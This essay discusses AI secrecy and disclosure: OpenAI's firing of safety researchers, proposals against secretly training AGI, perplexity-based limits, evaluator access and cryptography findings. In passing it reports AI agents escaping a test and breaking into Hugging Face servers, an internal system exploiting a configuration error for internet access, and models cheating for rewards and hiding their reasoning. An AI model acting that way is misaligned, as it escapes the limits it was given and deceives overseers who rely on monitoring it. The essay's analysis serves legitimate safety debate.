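On 9 October 2026 OpenAI publicly defended firing three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the week before. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Two of the three researchers had helped investigate the break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

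OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, an internal investigation found a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' own letter. OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It said many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations, it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it generally kept employment matters private.

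The researchers disputed this account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

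Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean it suspected him of leaking intellectual property, and he denied ever sharing any. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

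thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI had not commented at all. Neither fact helps much. The outsiders had not seen the evidence, and the people at OpenAI may have been loyal, afraid or bound by the same rules.

Both sides could be describing the same events honestly. A researcher may remove everything he considers sensitive and still leave in something his employer considers a secret. This risk is especially high in research on monitoring, because explaining why a new model's reasoning is harder to read may require explaining how the company trained it, which the company may want to hide from rivals. But OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and it has not said publicly what else happened.

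In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, for alleged leaks (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later told Dwarkesh Patel that his alleged leak was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive.

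OpenAI could let someone both sides trust read its investigation and say publicly whether the three shared a training method, a safety finding or something else. That would reveal no secret and need not reveal much about them. Until that happens, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a real leak or used its confidentiality rules to remove critics.

The dismissals may discourage other staff from warning outsiders, whichever account is true. An employee who knows she must never describe a training method can still warn METR about a dangerous test result. If she knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outsiders, she may decide to say nothing. American trade secret law would give her little protection. It gives immunity to employees who report a suspected violation of the law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but METR is neither, and a model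 can become harder to monitor without anyone breaking a law. OpenAI's new contracts with outside assessors could solve part of this problem if they state which records the assessors may see and what employees may tell them.

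## What silence does to strategy and public debate

Safety researchers, funders and governments base their plans on what they can find out about AI, so they have less information to plan with when an employee decides not to warn METR. In the 2019 LessWrong debate on timelines, the commenter who wanted forecasters to publish their probability distributions named four harms of keeping a field's reasoning private. Safety researchers will be wrong more often and so work on the wrong things. They will waste time re-deriving each other's arguments and working out whom to trust. People will find it harder to coordinate because they can't be sure what others believe. Outsiders, including other AI researchers, will take the field less seriously.

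### The four costs in practice

Some people who doubt that anyone can make AI safe in time want to raise the intelligence of future researchers, which could take decades. In a 2025 LessWrong thread, *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, one participant said they had raised this idea with more than five funders concerned about AI catastrophe. All of them answered that it didn't matter, because AGI would come soon. The participant thought that many people who expected AGI soon could repeat the arguments but had never tried to work out the timing for themselves. Another participant objected that it is normal to get arguments from other people and then check them.

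Nobody can check an argument they haven't heard. A funder whose trusted friend says advanced AI is coming "soon, but I can't tell you why" may turn down a twenty-year project for a bad reason and never find out. But more discussion doesn't always help. *Enough about AI timelines* criticizes people who plan without considering dates later than their median, and suggests they would have done better to hear roughly 90% less of the discussion.

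The second cost, wasted effort, is hard to see from outside, but the same LessWrong thread has a likely case. One commenter listed insights from the past ten years of alignment research. One was that people can specify an AI's goals by describing a process that would produce them, without yet knowing what the goals are. The commenter had not understood this until somebody published an example, and thought MIRI's researchers might have known it before 2015, but wasn't sure. If they did know, someone later had to work it out again. (They may never have meant to hide it. An idea that nobody writes down is as useless to a newcomer as a secret.)

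Silence makes coordination harder because people need to know what others know as well as the facts. Suppose three laboratories would each slow down if they were sure the other two would. All three leaders may want to slow down, yet none does because each has only heard the others sound confident in public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

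A public letter can fix part of this problem. Several OpenAI employees endorsed the 2024 open letter about secrecy anonymously because they feared retaliation, Kokotajlo explained in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Laboratories still have a reason to race, because none can slow down alone without falling behind, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. But learning that their rivals are also worried gives them a reason to start negotiating.

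LessWrong's moderators featured a post about an AI "overhang", meaning that companies could already afford to build much larger models than they had. A reader asked why the post wasn't an information hazard. A moderator answered that many machine-learning researchers already believed there was an overhang, so hiding the idea would change little, while a good write-up might help people coordinate. Many people had also read the post elsewhere by then.

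Anthropic had a credibility problem when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and called the model too dangerous for general release. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of signalling "most powerful", and whether the company simply lacked the computing power to serve everyone. An Anthropic employee, Graham, made these suspicions a little easier to believe when he said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. About 50 partner organisations could test the model, but most commentators had to guess how dangerous it was. Despite the doubts, American financial regulators reportedly warned large banks about it.

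### When the argument may be wrong

The 2019 commenter's earlier point, that a researcher who is probably wrong risks little by publishing, has limits. Suppose publishing a correct argument would do harm *H*, while publishing a mistaken one would do good *B*, because somebody would correct it. If the argument has a probability *p* of being right, she should publish when

*p* / (1 − *p*) < *B* / *H*.

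If the harm is four times the benefit, she should publish when her argument is less than 20% likely to be right. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the limit falls to about 0.1%. So this is a poor reason to publish an ingredient for superintelligence, which could do enormous harm if it worked. It is a much better reason to publish an argument about timelines or strategy, because a correct one would usually do less damage.

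The commenter also thought safety researchers had no strong advantage over other thoughtful machine-learning researchers in predicting how AI will reach human level. If so, safety researchers should start with a fairly low *p* for their own theories, however convincing those theories seem in private.

### Public plans and secret methods

Jessica Taylor wanted to keep some technical details of dangerous technology secret but discuss strategy openly. She used "the public" to mean people who would be interested in the ideas, not everybody.

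Taylor argued that people who keep strategy secret must want the public to have better beliefs about it, worse beliefs, or exactly the beliefs it has now. If they want better beliefs, they should hold public discussions. Some of those would do harm, but she expected the good to outweigh it. If they want worse beliefs, the public has reason to think they are working against its interests. Taylor didn't discuss the third possibility, but the public's current level of ignorance is unlikely to be exactly right.

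She added that people do stupid things with AI because they have bad beliefs about strategy, and that rivals get frightened when they don't know each other's plans. Countries spy on each other partly to avoid arms races that begin with this fear.

Alice's defender, from the earlier debate about secret reasons, replied that these arguments supported only a general presumption in favor of open discussion. Taylor had written of "strong prior reasons" for wanting the public to understand AI strategy better, and one could say the same of nearly any subject. A researcher with specific evidence that a topic is dangerous may be right to set the presumption aside. Taylor's argument is also incomplete because one disastrous discussion may do more harm than a hundred useful ones do good. But anyone who likes secrecy can claim to have specific evidence of danger, so the presumption should at least decide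 the cases where nobody has produced any.

Taylor thought that secrecy of this kind came more often from "cliquish inner ring dynamics" than from plain selfishness. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum similarly recalled that, for some time, insiders often discouraged people outside MIRI's circle from holding large events on AI safety because it was so easy to run them badly. A badly run event could have hurt the cause, but it was unlikely to reveal how to build AI systems.

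Vaniver made the strongest reply to Taylor, arguing that others can infer technical details from a strategy. If a plan heavily emphasizes biosecurity, for example, listeners can infer that its author thinks biology is riskier than other sciences. Rivals do read plans this way, as the Soviet response to the Space Shuttle showed.

How much people learn from a plan depends on how specific it is. If the researcher with two techniques campaigns for a limit on the computing power used in any training run, people learn that she expects trouble soon. If she campaigns for a ban on one of her techniques, she reveals half her secret, and on the earlier figures a rival has only 199 candidates left for the other half. Hiding both techniques in a list of twenty that she wants banned would still cut the number of possible pairs from 19,900 to 190. She can safely argue for the general limit in public, but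 if she needs the specific ban, she should probably take it to a government in private.

### Training AGI in secret

Public debate about strategy, even if otherwise well informed, will go wrong if nobody outside the laboratories knows what their systems can do. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that companies might soon hide the most important capability. He guessed that companies usually announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed.

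He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer than that, while they used the system to automate their research and build more powerful ones. They would fear public anger, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Companies were also likely to improve their security, and as AI took over more of the research, fewer people would need to know about it.

Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum considered how automation would help a company keep such a secret. AI workers can't leave the building, their employer can read everything they write and erase their memories, and a handful of scientists might direct thousands of them. If an employee announced that AI had begun rapidly improving itself, people might take it for another exaggeration. But foreign spies would probably find out, satellites can photograph the data centres, and companies need to impress investors.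 The writer thought secrecy on this scale somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about.

A delay of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. If capability doubles every year and the public is six months behind, the best public model is about 70% as capable as the best secret one. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every two months, the same delay leaves the public model an eighth as capable. Steady progress inside the labs would then look like sudden jumps to outsiders.

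Kokotajlo's main fear was that only a few dozen people would check whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would choose which of those people's concerns to act on. The executives and officials might have to decide whether the AI should ever lie for the greater good, whom it should obey if the company and the government disagreed, and whether to pay for a redesign that would make its thoughts easier to monitor.

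Most flaws in an AI system eventually show up, and people can fix them. But some flaws would make the system try to hide them, and Kokotajlo thought that even one such flaw could be catastrophic once AI was more capable than its makers. He thought a hurried, secret project would most likely end with AI that its leaders wrongly believed to be safe. Even if the AI was safe, a tiny group would control it and could use it to take power. He expected the leaders to tell the President early, since a President who shared the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor.

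Kokotajlo once thought openness was bad because, like Bostrom, he feared it would intensify the race. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. He had also paid too little attention to the danger of concentrated power because he assumed it would be enough for good people to get AGI first.

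The claim about rivals is the most doubtful part of this. Even a laboratory that already spends all it can must choose what to spend it on. When OpenAI announced o1, competitors learned that training models to reason at length was worth trying. Announcing a capability can therefore help a rival that cannot spend any more, particularly a small one without spies.

His proposal reduces this problem because companies would not publish weights or code. Once their systems passed a stated level, they would publish their best internal test scores. They would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use internally. They would also publish a safety case, which is a written argument that their work is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it online without approval. Chief executives would promise not to train AGI secretly.

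Kokotajlo hoped his proposal would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Ten thousand researchers are roughly 300 times as many as a few dozen, though they would know less about how the company had trained the model, and many would probably spend only a few hours on it. The proposal would let some dangerous people learn about new capabilities sooner. He accepted this drawback but expected companies and officials to exaggerate it. He was less confident in the particular measures than in the general argument.

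A LessWrong reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that openness would not stop power from concentrating. The reader argued that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligence gets the power. If developers choose in private, they have it, and if they tell the President, the President can take it. If they announce everything and try to let the public decide democratically, the government may take control of the process, or the result may be bad because nobody knows how to combine the wishes of all humanity fairly. This is a good argument against expecting openness to prevent the concentration of power. It is a weaker argument for secrecy, since the public can't resist a seizure of power it doesn't know about, and it barely affects the argument for having more people look for hidden flaws.

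### The unreleased models of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more capable than the ones they sold. It cited more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026), many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new ones. Another option was to keep future frontier models for internal use only, an outcome very close to the one Kokotajlo had warned about.

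The employees said that more capable models were better at cheating to earn rewards during training and showed less of their real reasoning. They could see the models but spoke anonymously, so readers had little way to judge how typical their fears were. Public evidence of the models' capabilities was better. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of a research version of Claude. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean, a program for checking proofs, had formally verified the proof. Business Today adds that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of other results.

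None of this confirms Kokotajlo's estimate of three to nine months. A large lead in ability could take a long or short time to build, and he was estimating the time until a company announces a capability, which it may do long before a release or without one. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says the company reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and had no plans to release the model. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions. The public knew that the model existed and was better, which is useful but much less than the scores and outside access Kokotajlo wanted.

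Anthropic answered the November report by saying "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as Kokotajlo also believed. It said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI had already disclosed that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the Axios report. Neither company announced a general halt.

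Politicians reacted within hours. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. They were responding to a journalist's summary of claims by unnamed people about models that almost nobody outside the companies could examine. With published test results, the politicians could have argued about what the models did instead of whether to believe the employees.

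### Did the warnings create the laboratories?

People who warn about superintelligence also tell others that somebody might be able to build it. Landau-Taylor (2025) argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that such warnings inspired the companies they were meant to restrain. He was active in the LessWrong community from 2012 to about 2016 and saw some of this happen.

Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to the institute that later became MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the movement, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference organised to spread concern about the subject, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which also funded MIRI, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Anthropic's founders cited ideas about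 alignment when they left OpenAI in 2021 to start a rival. From 2015 to 2022, leaders of the effective altruism movement also openly helped the laboratories recruit.

Landau-Taylor says this was predictable. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them then the head of MIRI, why they expected their campaign to help when it might inspire people to build AI faster. Both knew the argument and thought it entirely plausible that they would make things worse. Neither explained why they expected the benefits to outweigh the harm.

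This history weakens an analogy from the 2019 debate. The commenter who listed the four costs recalled an older dispute about whether to publish the idea that AI might rapidly improve itself. The commenter thought publishing had clearly been right, even though it might have pushed researchers towards building such systems. Publishing looks much less clearly right if the same body of ideas helped start three leading laboratories. The warnings gave the founders a reason to think that superintelligence was possible and would be immensely powerful, though they offered no technical method. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard.

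It is much harder to say how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. DeepMind might have found other investors, and other people might have founded a company like OpenAI a year or two later. By the earlier reasoning about counterfactual delay, only that difference in timing counts against the warnings, and Landau-Taylor doesn't estimate it. His evidence shows that the warnings influenced founders and investors at several companies, so the effect is unlikely to be zero. Some leading figures in the movement have since said they regret helping to launch the laboratories.

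Landau-Taylor also doubts that slowing AI down would help. He sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a delay could leave less competent people to deal with it. Several LessWrong readers replied that they wanted the time for technical research, which accumulates whether or not governments improve. One of them was pessimistic about solving the technical problems even in a hundred years. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* agreed that the safety movement had helped start a race but still favoured slowing down, because smaller disasters would probably come first and people would need time to learn from them.

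Landau-Taylor also predicted that if campaigners convinced the American government of AI's power, it would develop AI for the military instead of stopping it. One reader said this worry was why people in the movement had mostly avoided governments until two or three years earlier. In other words, they had told technology investors about superintelligence for a decade while saying little to the people who could regulate it. Another reader wished they had tried governments sooner, since soldiers and officials are more used to thinking about enemies and less inclined to "move fast and break things". That reader admitted it could have gone either way.

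A third reader thought government money would help safety more than capabilities. By this reader's figures, the world was spending about $100 million a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. An extra $1 billion for each would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capabilities spending by half a percent. That only helps if governments spend some of the money on safety and researchers can use it well.

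Politicians have since responded in different ways. Gary Marcus complains in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that predictions of imminent AGI convinced the government and led it "to try to seize the tech". Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* describes a congresswoman's call to ban superintelligence and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to punish developing it with 20-year prison terms. The White House accepted a promise by technology executives to police themselves. Landau-Taylor was right that governments would not simply regulate AI to a halt, but some politicians now want them to.

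Silence would have made the second group smaller too. An organiser with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, replied to Landau-Taylor that countries will sign and enforce a treaty only if their leaders see the need for it, and that in a democracy this requires voters who understand the danger. A campaign can't explain the danger to voters without investors hearing the same message.

### Builders and worriers

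It remains unclear whether people who come to believe in short timelines mostly try to build AI or to make it safer. An Effective Altruism Forum user worried that an investor who believed in short timelines but not in the danger would rush to invest in the AI race.

A researcher who had published a paper on timelines replied that this had not happened much. Few people both sincerely believed that AI companies could set up a global totalitarian state within five years and felt relaxed about it. Venture capitalists who expected AI companies' revenue to grow a hundredfold mostly wanted to fund small firms building products on existing models, because their funds were too small to invest in the big laboratories. The researcher had seen no jump in the share price of the AI chipmaker Nvidia when the paper came out.

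The share price is weak evidence, since a paper could influence a few important people without moving the market. The researcher also acknowledged that the people who got in touch were not a fair sample. Very rich investors might already have better information, in which case the paper would have done little harm, but they would also be the least likely to tell the researcher what they had learned from it.

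Counting the people a warning convinces can also mislead. Suppose it convinces 1,000 people, of whom 990 each give $10,000 to safety research and 10 each put $100 million into an AI laboratory. The first group is 99 times larger, but it contributes about $10 million against the second group's $1 billion. The history of DeepMind and OpenAI suggests that a few converts can matter this much. Mechanize, an AI company whose founders included people from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is a later and smaller example.

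Forecasts of short timelines also reach people already building AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that employees of AI companies were widely reading *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI progress turns catastrophic. The scenario could have encouraged some of them to hurry and others to take more care. Many builders are worried too, as the 1,386 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show, but nearly all the signatories presumably kept working for the companies they wanted governments to be able to slow down.

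## Disclosing progress without disclosing methods

Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who signed "Pacing the Frontier", has since suggested a way to measure the pace. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives internal figures for how well successive OpenAI models predict text. Laboratories usually keep such figures private. The essay doesn't explain how OpenAI achieved them.

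Partial disclosure means publishing a result, measurement or probability while withholding the method or reasoning behind it. How much it helps depends on who can see which information and how much everyone else has to take on trust.

### What log-perplexity measures

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions or reason at length.

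To measure log-perplexity, developers give the model a text it has not trained on and record the probability *p* it assigns to each actual next token. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens. Suppose the text has three tokens and the model assigns them probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. The values of −ln *p* are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, so the log-perplexity is 0.80. A lower number means better prediction, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score zero.

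| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Unknown |

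(The middle column assumes natural logarithms, which are standard. It gives the probability that would produce the same score if the model assigned it to every correct token.)

A rise from 37% to 47% seems small for the difference between a chatbot and a system that solves problems mathematicians had been stuck on for years. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He still prefers this measure to benchmarks because benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. The tests people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy for GPT-4, and giving today's tests to those older models would make little sense.

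Some researchers think task performance is more predictable than this suggests. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple formula could predict scores on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget. But publishing such forecasts with their inputs would reveal a company's training budget. A formula for existing benchmarks also can't predict abilities that nobody has thought to test.

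### What the figures gave away

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought this was "outweighed by the urgency of establishing shared safety measures". He gave no model sizes, amounts of computing power or training data, and did not describe the research that had improved the scores.

The figures revealed more than a ranking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. It then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2, and OpenAI has an internal model that scores better still. A rival deciding how much to spend on pretraining now has good evidence that it can still produce large gains. Pachocki attributed the sharp improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment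 in computing power. A rival can learn from his explanation roughly where to look for similar gains, though it could have guessed much of this from using GPT-6.2.

OpenAI disclosed evidence that something works but kept the ingredient secret. This seems a reasonable trade for a company that already sells the results. Doing the same would be riskier for the researcher with the two techniques, because her rivals have no product to learn from and may not know there is anything to find.

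Pachocki also wrote that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and that AI might start finding such insights about pretraining in large numbers as soon as 2027. If it does, her silence will protect her lead for less time. Suppose she has the usual twenty rivals, each with a 5% chance a year of finding her idea, and a laboratory adds 1,000 AI agents, each with a 1% chance a year. The average wait before someone else finds it falls from a year to about five weeks.

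### A common limit on progress

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. After reaching the milestone, they would agree on the next limit.

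Limiting perplexity has an advantage over limiting computing power. If a company secretly discovered a method that made training ten times more efficient, it could build a much better model without using more computing power. A limit on perplexity would still apply to that model, and nobody would have to name the method. A commentator from METR, the outside evaluator, made a similar point in a reaction Mowshowitz collected. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit, and Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

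The measure's biggest drawback is that it covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz thinks it misses at least half of what matters, and OpenAI's history supports him. Its score hardly moved from 2023 to late 2025, while OpenAI taught its models to reason at length and they became far more capable. A company that had reached the limit could spend its money on the later stages of training instead. If the researcher's techniques improved those stages, the limit would not slow their use.

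Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Say one model splits a file of 4,000 characters into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.80, while another splits it into 800 tokens and scores 0.95. The second looks worse. But multiplying each score by the number of tokens gives a total of 800 for the first model and 760 for the second, so the second actually predicted the file better. Dividing by characters instead of tokens fixes this problem. (OpenAI itself changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether its graph corrects for that.)

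Agreeing on the test text is harder. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own company code that it had kept out of training. Outsiders can't run the test without the code, and predicting one company's code may not be a good measure of general intelligence. Mowshowitz says OpenAI admits that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but could not rule it out.

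Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum" for no particular reason, and no model can always predict which. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the remaining avoidable error, and so does an improvement from 0.70 to 0.65. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger gains in ability. Developers would therefore have to set later limits closer together, without knowing how close they should be.

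Mowshowitz suggests that every laboratory start by publishing scores for its own successive models, even if nobody can compare them across companies. This is a good first step, since a sudden improvement within one company is worth knowing about. But publication would remain voluntary, so a company could release only the figures that support its case. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes previously unreported data on how AI speeds up the company's own research. Scientific American reports that sceptics saw such announcements as business strategy, and quotes one academic who called the talk of self-improvement a "hype train".

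A company can publish its own figures without anyone's agreement, but an agreement among companies to limit progress may be illegal in the United States. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat such an agreement among competitors as a restriction on output, and that good intentions would probably not save one made only to restrict production. Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust exemption, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that the idea has met resistance in Washington. OpenAI's Chris Lehane says the companies can work together on safety without an exemption, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. That may be true of sharing safety research, but an agreed limit on progress looks much more like the conduct antitrust law forbids.

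### Letting evaluators inside

Two months before Pachocki's essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had proposed showing much more to far fewer people. Each frontier company would give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI said it would follow.

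Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian states. None of this requires companies to publish their methods. He wants stronger protection against model theft and distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into five principles for legislation. According to a hostile summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would disclose serious incidents to the public but could share sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators. The law would also have testers attack each company's defences to find out how well it protects its weights and algorithms.

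Pachocki's approach lets anyone see the number, but they have to trust OpenAI that it is correct. Under Amodei's, the public instead has to trust the evaluators, who can check almost anything. The two would work well together, since an evaluator inside OpenAI could run the perplexity test and confirm the result. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose post Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contains similar scores, although he has no inside information.

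This kind of confirmation matters because nobody can see a model's training from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself with the nuclear arms treaties he cites. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them.

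Commercial secrecy has already limited what evaluators get to see. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Payment is another concern. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator earning $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason not to embarrass it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though the article points out that one of METR's funders has personal ties to Anthropic's leaders.

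### A warning without the details

Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days. The maker writes a fix and sends it to users. The finder then publishes the details, and may publish them without a fix if the deadline passes. Secrecy protects users while they wait, and the deadline stops the maker from putting off the fix forever.

OpenAI and Anthropic made an announcement on 5 December 2026 that fits this procedure badly. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten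 AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, while the National Security Agency had warned that week of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems.

Governments had already approved new standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, that do not share these weaknesses. But banks, governments and device makers have to replace the old cryptography themselves, since no single company can send everyone a patch, and an attacker can record encrypted messages now to read later. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They gave no date for publishing the details. Any fixed deadline would be either too early for the slowest users or too distant to put pressure on anyone.

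The announcement still helps an attacker a little. An attacker can infer that the weaknesses probably lie in the kinds of cryptography the new standards replace, since moving to those standards removes the problem. The attacker also learns that two laboratories found the weaknesses independently in recent months. This suggests that other laboratories with similar models could find them soon, which strengthens the case for a quick warning over silence. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

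Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a report that the National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to have continued and argued that stopping would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details endangered nobody and let others check the attacks. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone could run the HAWK attack code on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was subtler. A computer-checked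 proof could help, but experts would still need to make sure that it proved the right statement.

Outsiders have to trust the two companies and the government about the December findings. If a weakness is severe enough, the companies could offer better evidence without publishing the attack. A sceptic could create a fresh key, and a laboratory could forge a signature that only the key's owner should be able to make. This would show that the attack works, but it would also reveal which algorithm is vulnerable, so it might be sensible to wait until most users have switched to another one.

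A warning that cryptography could be broken is useful even without the method, because people can replace it without knowing how the attack works. A similar warning about superintelligence would be much less useful because there is no defence to install, though a government that believed the warning might act faster to impose a general limit on AI development.

### Showing an idea to a few readers

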